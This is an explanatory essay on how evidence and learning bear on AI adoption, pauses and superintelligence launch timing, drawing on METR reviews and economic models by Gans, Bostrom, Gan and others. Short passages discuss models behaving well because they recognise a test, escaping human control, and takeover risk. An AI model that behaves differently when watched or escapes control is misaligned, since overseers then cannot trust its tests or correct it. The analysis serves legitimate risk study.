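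Misread evidence can be worse than no evidence. The rule that learning never does harm assumes that the decision-maker interprets the evidence correctly. The developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a 50 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Without a test, its best choice is never to publish, which is worth 0. If it waits for a test that catches 95 percent of dangerous models, and publishes only after a clean result, it can expect a gain of 3.5. If the test catches only half of them and the developer still assumes it catches 95 percent, the expected result is a loss of 10.

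### An outside review of a low-risk finding

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

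This supports a low estimate for the models of July 2026 but is much less reassuring about their successors. If limited capabilities are what keeps the risk low, the argument weakens with each more capable model, and the tests might not show when it no longer holds. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

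METR reached a similar judgement about a different danger, AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### False alarms

Later evidence sometimes rightly weakens a warning. In the late 1960s, some scientists claimed that the exhaust from a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners would erode the ozone layer. Environmental activists campaigned against the aircraft, and Congress eventually ended the American programme. Scientists later found that the aircraft posed no great danger to ozone, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the opinion magazine *Reason*. The ozone warning may not have been decisive, since opponents also objected to the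 noise and the cost. But a cancelled aircraft programme is hard to restart, so a false alarm can have permanent effects too.

The same article, published seven years after the discovery of the ozone hole, put "crisis" in quotation marks when it discussed CFCs. One false alarm can make the next warning look false. In the early 1980s, someone who remembered the false alarm about airliners could reasonably have expected the CFC warning to fade in the same way, and for a few years model results supported that expectation.

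Negative learning can also cause false alarm. When American birth rates rose during the baby boom, forecasters raised their long-term fertility forecasts, but the rise was temporary. AI tests may similarly exaggerate danger. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated their fictional dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on how AIs behave in fiction. A bad score on such a test may therefore overstate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work.

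A warning system can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a danger is real 10 percent of the time, and an alarm sounds in 90 percent of those cases and in 30 percent of the harmless ones. Three alarms in four are false, but each one raises the probability of danger from 10 to 25 percent. A precaution that costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking after an alarm but not before. If it costs 30, the alarm isn't enough to justify it.

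### What makes evidence more robust

Evidence is most useful when it would look different if the danger were real. For AI, this means testing models in situations unlike their training. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. The model matched the best results on the fictional dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the training data, and it did best on a broader automated audit. The improvement is more convincing because the training was so unlike the test. But the experiments used older models, and an audit would lose some of its value if developers began to train for it.

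Analysts can also widen their ranges to allow for processes that nobody has thought of. In 1994 the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter proposed using the record of past errors in physical measurements to correct for overconfidence in estimates of environmental risk. A wider range would have made the ozone modellers' estimate of 2 to 4 percent a weaker reason to wait, though it would not have identified the missing reaction. How much to widen the range is a matter of judgement, and a wide enough range makes almost any precaution look justified.

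Outside scrutiny helps because outsiders may notice what a model or a test leaves out. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish their evidence along with their conclusions, so that rival companies can try to replicate the work and independent scientists can judge both the company and its evaluators. Outside scientists also have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do.

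Companies have commercial reasons to withhold that evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside scientists cannot check which is best.

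## Learning that requires building or using the risky system

Restricting a risky technology can also limit what people learn about it. A government that limits the use of an AI system learns less about how people misuse it, and one that stops developers from training stronger models cannot test those models. If the missing evidence would have shown the technology to be safe, the restriction could last indefinitely. Economists who model this problem disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

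### A model in which time alone brings the evidence

The economy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model has many sectors. Each one uses an old technology or switches to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The model has four steps:

- Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster. The probability that it will is μ, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year.
- A disaster makes the technology harmful in every sector that uses it. The yearly damage is δ times the technology's output, and δ differs between sectors.
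- After a disaster, each sector that uses the new technology tries to return to the old one. With probability η it cannot, and the damage continues forever.
- Each year without a disaster lowers μ, as in the earlier calculation about quiet years.

Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, gₒ and gₙ their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. In the form that their numerical example takes, a planner acting for the whole of society should switch a sector when

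N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster comes this year and leaves the sector stuck. The bracketed term is a stuck sector's loss, which is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

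For the example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance that a disaster is coming at 20 percent. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to count lesser disasters. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times output, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Their condition gives these paths:

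| Years since the start | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6 percent growth | Sectors using the new technology, 3.8 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Under 1 percent |
| 20 | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | All | 58 percent |
| 60 | All | All |

Adoption starts slowly because the two technologies are equally productive at first, so a sector has little to gain by taking the risk. It later speeds up because the damage the planner can tolerate is roughly proportional to 1/μ, so it roughly doubles each time μ halves. As a result, many more sectors can adopt late in the process than early on.

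The faster-growing technology overtakes the old one sooner, so its first users switch after about 9 years instead of 18. It then spreads more slowly, because the damage from a disaster would grow along with it. With a 4 percent discount rate, the present value of permanent damage is 500 times its current yearly amount at 3.8 percent growth, compared with 71 times at 2.6 percent growth. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

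This surprising result depends on the discount rate. At 5 percent, with everything else unchanged, full adoption takes about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the order reverses. The model also assumes that the planner knows how large the damage would be, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) objects that this rules out learning about the damage.

Learning in the model does not depend on adoption. The disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so a society that adopts nothing gets the same evidence as one that adopts the technology everywhere, without risking any damage. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk.

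### When the evidence comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) replaced this assumption. In its two-period model, each unit of AI use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, does damage d. Because d is larger than b, nobody would knowingly use harmful AI. A planner chooses what share x of all possible uses to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this with probability x, which rises from zero with no use to certainty with universal use.

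Suppose that people can abandon AI in the second period, and that the planner will go ahead then unless it finds harm. Writing β for the discount factor, one more unit of early use is worth

b − μd + βμ(d − b).

The first part, b − μd, is the ordinary expected gain. The rest is the value of the evidence, because more use makes the planner more likely to discover harmful AI and avoid a net loss of d − b later. In what Gans calls lab learning, which corresponds to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, the chance of discovery does not depend on use. The last term then disappears, and early use has no value as evidence. The disagreement is therefore about whether the chance of discovering harm rises with use.

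With learning from use, universal adoption can be worthwhile even for a planner who expects it to do more harm than good in the first period. The condition is

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

If b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9, a planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If using AI provides evidence about the harm and adoption is reversible, the threshold rises to 39 percent. (This figure uses a plus sign in the denominator of the formula, which follows from the payoff in the proof. Gans's draft has a minus sign there.)

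The next table applies Gans's payoffs to these figures, with the laboratory discovering harmful AI half the time. Each entry is the best share of uses to allow in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing learned | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible | Use, reversible | Use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | None | 100 percent | 69 percent |
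| 27 percent | None | None | None | 100 percent | 45 percent |
| 35 percent | None | None | None | 100 percent | None |

If the evidence comes from a laboratory and adoption is irreversible, the planner should wait in every row, which is Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay. If the evidence comes from use and adoption is reversible, the planner should allow all uses at once. If the evidence comes from use but adoption is irreversible, the planner may do best to allow some uses and hold back the rest until it knows more. In the 27 percent row, that means starting with 45 percent of uses even though the planner expects a loss in the first period.

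The case for faster adoption depends on the harm being bearable and showing up quickly. If the damage is 100 instead of 4, learning from universal use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 1.9 percent. A longer future would raise this threshold, because the knowledge would stay useful for more years, but only if the harm stops when people stop using AI.

### Buying information at a limited cost

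Universal use can reveal whether an AI is harmful, but it risks more damage than a small trial. Gans's model favours universal use because the chance of discovery is proportional to the amount of use, but many harms would show up in a small trial. In the 35 percent row, suppose a trial covering 5 percent of uses would expose a harmful AI nine times in ten. Running the trial and expanding only after a good result is worth 0.47, while universal use from the start is worth 0.19. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) similarly recommends small-scale experiments over a pause because they can identify harms while people can still limit the damage.

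Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build such a trial into regulation. The regulator chooses between immediate release and a sandbox, a controlled setting for experiments. After any experiment, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system to the public or must withdraw it. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax on expected harm does not, because developers hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

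*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, wait for better AI, or run a pilot, a limited project that brings no operating income but prepares the firm for a later decision. The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the value it is expected to add to that decision. In one example with invented figures, installing the system now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014, and the pilot 0.117 after its cost of 0.12. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.223 for the pilot. If the installed system could absorb 80 percent of later improvements in AI instead of 20 percent, installing it now would be the best choice, worth 0.358.

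Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, is writing about business risk. In the model, a pilot teaches a firm how to use AI, but not whether the project is viable, let alone whether it is dangerous. The firm can lose no more than it spends on the pilot. The cost rule still applies to a safety trial, but a trial of a dangerous system can itself do harm, so the rule has to count that risk as well as the money spent.

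### A limit that moves with the evidence

In these models, a planner chooses the level of AI use that is best for society. In practice, companies make most of these decisions and bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of the damage in their sector, so they treat damage of four times output as if it were twice output. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, such firms would complete adoption after about 30 years with the slower technology and 40 with the faster one, compared with 43 and 59 for the planner.

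When a firm knows more than its regulator, more evidence can make matters worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI project brings a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss to society of 4 if it is dangerous, but the firm bears only 2 of that loss. Society should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 20 percent, while the firm will go ahead if it is below 33 percent. At 40 percent, neither should go ahead. If early trials then pass without an accident and the chance falls to 30 percent, the firm proceeds and society's expected loss is 0.5. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) calls this "weak optimism" and shows that, for society, it is the worst way for a firm to learn.

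Their remedy is a limit on how far the firm can develop or deploy the technology. Below the limit, the firm pays no tax and makes its own decisions. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. It loosens the limit as its own evidence becomes more reassuring and tightens it as the evidence gets worse.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case. Society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had made every decision itself, however the firm learns and however much more risk it is willing to take than society. A firm that stops before the limit has seen evidence bad enough to discourage even a risk-taker, so the regulator would also have stopped on the same evidence. A firm that reaches the limit stops where the regulator would have. The regulator never has a reason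 to abandon the rule partway through.

The guarantee applies to expected results, so a disaster remains possible. It also depends on the regulator's beliefs, and a regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the limit too high.

In that model, evidence comes only from developing the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add evidence that arrives with time, since a side effect may appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough. The regulator then caps the technology's scale in each period so that the firm can expand only gradually. The same guarantee holds. They do not say how high the caps should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

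A 2023 open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think this request now seems premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The second reason is better, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, but researchers could not have measured the abilities of later models until someone built them.

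### Learning by cutting back

Reducing a risky activity can be as informative as expanding it. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2012) describes a government that does not know whether greenhouse gases or a natural trend, such as rising solar activity, is warming the planet. Both explanations predict the same warming at current emissions, so the government cannot learn which is correct by continuing its current policy.

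As an invented example, suppose both explanations predict 0.2°C of warming per decade, and random variation adds or subtracts up to 0.1°C, with every value equally likely. If the world halves its emissions, the greenhouse explanation predicts 0.1°C and the natural one still predicts 0.2°C. Warming of less than 0.1°C would then rule out the natural explanation, and warming of more than 0.2°C would rule out the greenhouse one. There is a 50 percent chance of one of these results. Raising emissions by half also separates the two predictions by 0.1°C, so it gives the same chance.

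Cutting emissions and raising them are equally informative experiments, but a government that has raised emissions cannot take the gas back, while one that has cut them can still burn the saved fuel later if the gases prove harmless. Van Wijnbergen and Willems conclude that even a government with doubts about the cause of warming should cut emissions, and may have reason to cut them more than a government with no doubts.

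Their historical example is acid rain. In the 1960s more and more Norwegian lakes and streams were turning acidic, and people disputed whether pollution was to blame. Governments cut sulphur emissions drastically anyway, and after several years the acidity fell, which left little doubt that pollution was the cause. The climate responds more slowly, and they estimate that a change in emissions takes about ten years to noticeably affect temperature.

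The same method could work for some effects of AI. If teachers suspect that chatbots are harming learning, some schools could stop using them and compare their results with those of other schools. They would also learn how hard it is to stop, which Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume. But cutting back reveals only effects that already exist. Acidity fell because sulphur was already reaching the lakes, whereas using today's AI models less would reveal very little about a danger that only stronger models pose.

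### Whether safety research needs frontier systems

Some AI developers argue that they have to build and release advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the best way to make a system safe is "iteratively and gradually releasing it" and learning from experience (quoted in Koh and Sanguanmoo). Anthropic's Dario Amodei described continuous monitoring of models as a way to ensure that "we don't get taken by surprise" (also quoted in Koh and Sanguanmoo). In 2026, Gan reports, Amodei said that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier.

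These statements make a serious case for learning from the risky systems themselves. Real users find failures that no tester thought of, and stronger models help researchers do better work. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that dangerous tendencies could change suddenly with scale. If they do, a safety method that works on small models could fail on large ones, and researchers who had studied only small models would be wrongly confident in it.

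However, researchers can answer many questions with systems that are smaller, older or closed to the public. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues described in the previous section used older models, yet they showed that training can improve a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. That warning about the method is useful whether or not anyone builds a larger model. Researchers can also study a new model's abilities before its release. Altman's argument supports gradual release, but it does not show that a developer has to release a model widely to learn anything important about it.

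The need for capable research tools also doesn't determine how fast to build the next model. Amodei's point about productivity concerns models that already exist, and Gan reports that Amodei wants to slow capability gains to allow another year or two for safety research and testing. A laboratory could hold its best model at the current level and use it for that work.

Gan calculates when it would be better to wait for stronger models before adding a year of safety research. In the scenario described earlier, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent without the additional research. Even if such research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, doing it at the start is best. Waiting is noticeably better only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for later models. Waiting about nine months then reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared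 with 30 percent for an immediate start. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Still, by this calculation, a developer who wants to wait would have to show both that stronger models are better tools and that early findings stop applying.

The developers' claim is most convincing for questions about a particular new model, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. But society needs the test results only if someone intends to build that model. The need to test a model is therefore a weak reason to build it, though it is a good reason to test it thoroughly before training its successor.

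### What nobody can learn safely

Different questions about AI require different amounts of exposure to danger:

| Question | Least exposure likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a training method work in situations unlike the training? | Experiments on small or older models, repeated on newer ones |
| What can a new model do? | Tests of the trained model before release |
| How will people misuse it, and what failures will they find? | A limited release that the developer can withdraw |
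| Can an organisation still manage without it? | A temporary withdrawal |
| How will students, workers and companies change their behaviour over several years? | Long and fairly wide use |
| Would a system that could escape human control try to do so? | A real opportunity to escape |

The last two rows are the hard cases. Gans argues that laboratories work best for studying things that behave the same way outside, such as medicines and building materials, and less well when people adapt. Generative AI may seem to discourage students in a short experiment but still help them in the long run through personal tuition. A social media algorithm may look harmless at first but change behaviour after millions of people use it. Society can learn about these effects only by accepting some harm, which is tolerable if society can still change course afterwards.

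Very rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million tasks that resemble real work, all completed without a failure. Developers can run many of these in simulation, but only real use can show whether the simulation was realistic.

The question of whether a model would escape is different because a test is safe only if the model cannot escape. A capable model may recognise this and behave well for that reason, as in other tests. Giving it a real opportunity would remove the doubt, but if it escaped and nobody could regain control, the answer would come too late to improve any later decision. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as studies of what happens inside a model, or decide without knowing.

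## How long to delay, and at what stage

A developer that cannot find out whether a system is dangerous may still be able to make it safer. In the adoption models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, waiting can reveal a danger but never reduces it. In other models, safety research can reduce the danger, so a delay can be worthwhile even if nobody learns more about the risk. The harm from delaying depends on what goes wrong in the meantime.

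### Binder's rule

Damon Binder proposed a very simple model in 2021. Humanity faces a background hazard of m per year from other dangers, and a one-off risk p when it launches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Safety research lowers p until the launch. According to the summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

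The chance of surviving both dangers, if the launch comes after t years, is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

Each further year of waiting lowers the first factor by the proportion m and raises the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that m is 0.1 percent and that p starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 percent. This proportional gain of 2.5 percent exceeds the loss of 0.1 percent, so humanity should wait. The gain shrinks as p falls, and it equals the loss after about 29 years, when the launch risk is just under 1 percent.

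### The 97 percent figure

Bostrom begins with a cruder choice, between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He gives people alive today an average of 40 more years. He then supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine that holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

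(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The limit depends mainly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. The inequality also values a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. Discounting future years at 3 percent lowers the original limit to about 44 percent. The inequality also compares acting now only with never acting. By the same test, the household should have felled its oak, when it would have done better to wait.

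Bostrom drops that restriction in the rest of the paper. People face a yearly hazard of death of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, while safety research lowers the launch risk at a continuous rate g. On these assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g).

If the risk is already below p*, the launch should happen immediately. The delays in the next table are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column is calculated from the formula.

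| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20 percent | If it starts at 50 percent | If it starts at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent | None | None | None |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
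| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by 0.1 percent a year, halving it would take almost 700 years, and everyone alive today would die before then. At 90 percent a year, the risk is soon so low that waiting another year would reduce it very little. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and research reduces it steadily but slowly.

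Discounting lengthens most of these delays, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the eight-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. For someone alive today, a year's delay means a roughly 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. Most of the delays in the table are short because this risk is high.

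Waiting poses a different risk to humanity as a whole than to individuals. When individuals die, others are born, so the long-term future is lost only if everyone dies or civilisation never recovers. Someone who gives future generations full weight would therefore replace the 2.5 percent with the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, as Binder's rule does. For a launch risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months, while the earlier example of Binder's rule gave 29 years, assuming a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. If that background risk were 1 percent a year, Binder's rule would give about eight years. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that very long delays can in theory be best on this view, if they lower existential risk.

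Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree by decades about the right delay, and no experiment would settle the disagreement. The interests of people alive today also conflict. In Bostrom's account, the old and the ill should usually prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they have less time to wait for a safer one.

### The case for a short, late pause

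So far, the assumption has been that the launch risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom expects progress in reducing it to be uneven, with a burst after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, but before they release it. Researchers could then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

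In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available and the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for the five years after that. A risk of 20 percent would fall to about 14 percent by the end of the first stage and 10 percent by the end of the second. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point, and a typical person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying in that year. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years, the length of the first two stages. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

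If the burst comes only after developers have built AGI, building it sooner can be an advantage. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk is again 20 percent. If people could choose the speed of development, they would do best to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on illustrative rates that he made up, and no one can yet check them on a finished AGI.

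He also adds imperfect safety tests, so the developer launches earlier after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, the tests lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, they shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raised the risk from 15 to 17 percent. The expected outcome improved in both cases because the developer could base the delay on the system's test results. This benefit disappears if developers ignore the results.

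Real pauses may go worse than modelled ones. Bostrom warns that people may find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Development may also move to less careful countries or to the military, and a temporary ban may become permanent. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that such leads are currently only a few months long.

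### What a month of pause is worth

In Bostrom's main model, a finished system does no harm while it waits for release. Gan drops this assumption. The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. If F is capability, on a scale from 0 to 1 over this period, the monthly hazard of catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

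The first term, h(F), is the hazard of running a model of capability F, which is present even when development stops. The second is the hazard of advancing to a stronger model, where k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained and Ḟ is the speed of the advance. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

A pause in development removes the second hazard while it lasts but leaves the first. It also gives researchers time to add to S. If the laboratory would afterwards follow the same path as before, only later, the net value of a short pause, per month, is

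mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge that a month adds, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of running the current model. The benefit is mA because new knowledge removes roughly the fraction m of all later hazard.

The scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because the probability is 1 − e^(−H) when the total hazard is H. At the usual level of safety research, m is 0.0861. Running the first model carries a hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so a month's pause at the start is worth

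0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

The next table applies Gan's formulas to later months.

| Month | Hazard still ahead, A | Benefit of a month's pause, mA | Hazard of standing still, w | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The net value reaches zero at month 15.9. By then the hazard still ahead has fallen by about a third, which lowers the benefit of new knowledge. The larger change is in w, which has grown more than thirtyfold because the laboratory is now running a far more dangerous model. After this point, pausing for a month with that model running does more harm than a month of research can prevent.

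### Early or late

The best plan in Gan's main scenario is to pause at the start. The laboratory stops capability research for 12 months and moves that computing power to safety research, raising its share from 5 to 55 percent. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, so this elevenfold increase makes safety knowledge grow only 2.16 times as fast. The year's research still removes about 89 percent of later hazard, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

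The next table gives Gan's results for the two conditions mentioned in the previous section, better research tools later and early findings that stop applying:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start of the pause | Probability of catastrophe, starting at once | Starting at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
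| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Better tools alone do not justify waiting, because the laboratory would still face the earlier hazards without the extra knowledge. When Gan stretched development from 18 to 36 months, the best time to start under both conditions combined moved to month 26, and the loss from starting immediately rose from three percentage points to about six.

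Gan and Bostrom disagree about timing mainly because they differ on two assumptions. Bostrom expects the most useful safety research to become possible only when the final system exists, and his main model treats that system as harmless until its release. In Gan's main scenario, early research protects every later model, and the last models are dangerous to run even inside the laboratory. Researchers could test part of this now by checking how many safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

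Gan also considered what happens if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing during the pause. When development resumes, the laboratory passes more quickly through the levels at which models are most dangerous to run. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability, by 7.7 points if it begins at month 15. A permanent limit on the share of computing power for capability research also raises it, by 5.4 points, because the laboratory then spends longer at every level.

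This benefit from catching up would shrink or vanish if moving fast were more dangerous. Gan assumes that the hazard of each advance depends on its size, not its speed. Bostrom lists the same sudden catch-up as one way a pause could backfire, because the world would have less time to adapt.

### Judgements behind the numbers

The most important inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not estimates from data. These include the 18 months, the 75 percent, and the group's view that a system of safety checks could lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan represented those checks as a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research, and chose the value of m that produces 40 percent. The reduction from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an assumption, and the 15 percent rests on both that assumption and another about how much faster the research goes with extra computing power.

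The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In a version of the model where research is a quarter as productive, a similar year-long pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 55.

Other forecasters give much lower risks than 75 percent. Gan cites a group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reran the model with full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent to answer a related question: how productive must safety research be before a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly hazard and a delay of at most a year? In all three cases, no regulator can keep both promises if research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the main scenario, and Gan found a policy that meets both limits if it is at least 69 percent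 as productive. These thresholds didn't change because Gan tightened the cap in line with the lower risk.

Those runs do not include new values for a pause, but the values follow from the formula. A lower overall risk shrinks A and w in the same proportion, so a pause still stops being worthwhile at month 15.9, though it removes less risk in absolute terms. The same 12-month pause at the start would cut a 25 percent risk to about 3 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 0.6 percent.

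Gan does not count the people who die while advanced AI is delayed, but Bostrom's figures make it possible to include them. If a catastrophe kills everyone and success brings 1,400 years of life, a year's delay benefits people alive today on balance when the risk of catastrophe at full speed is above about 3 percent. So a pause may be justified at risks far below 75 percent, even on a standard that favours speed. This result depends on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes and on no rival using the year to overtake.

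### When a rival may deploy first

Gan represents the rival by requiring that no stage of development come more than a year late. A leader with less time gains less from a pause. By the same formula, a six-month pause at the start would leave a 37 percent probability of catastrophe, and a three-month pause would leave 55 percent.

The pressure can be strong enough to remove the value of waiting altogether, according to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players race to deploy AGI, which is worth V if it is safe. The probability that it is safe is π, and deploying it costs I. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The player who comes second gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

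leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds

I/[(1 − 2S)π],

however terrible the catastrophe would be. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With invented figures of π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 200 and S = 0, players race once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 62.5. If the prize is 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each player prefers to lead, although both would get zero if neither deployed. Doubling D to 400 raises the second threshold to 112.5 and does not change the first.

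In ordinary investment problems, a firm that waits can avoid the leader's mistake. Here a player who waits still suffers any catastrophe the leader causes, and also gives up the prize. The temptation to go first is even greater for a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it believes its rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, it gains a further 20 by going first when D = 200. This gain grows with D, so the players who most fear catastrophe may be the most eager to race.

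Tan's result requires that, if the first player holds back, the rival deploys at the same moment and equally safely. A rival some months behind might instead reach a 90 percent chance of safety by the time it deployed. With D at 400 and a prize of 40, the first player's expected loss would then be 58 from leading and only 40 from following, so it should wait. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger catastrophe makes waiting more attractive. The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything also matters. Nobody has seen such a race finish, so Tan supports that assumption with arguments about what AGI could do.

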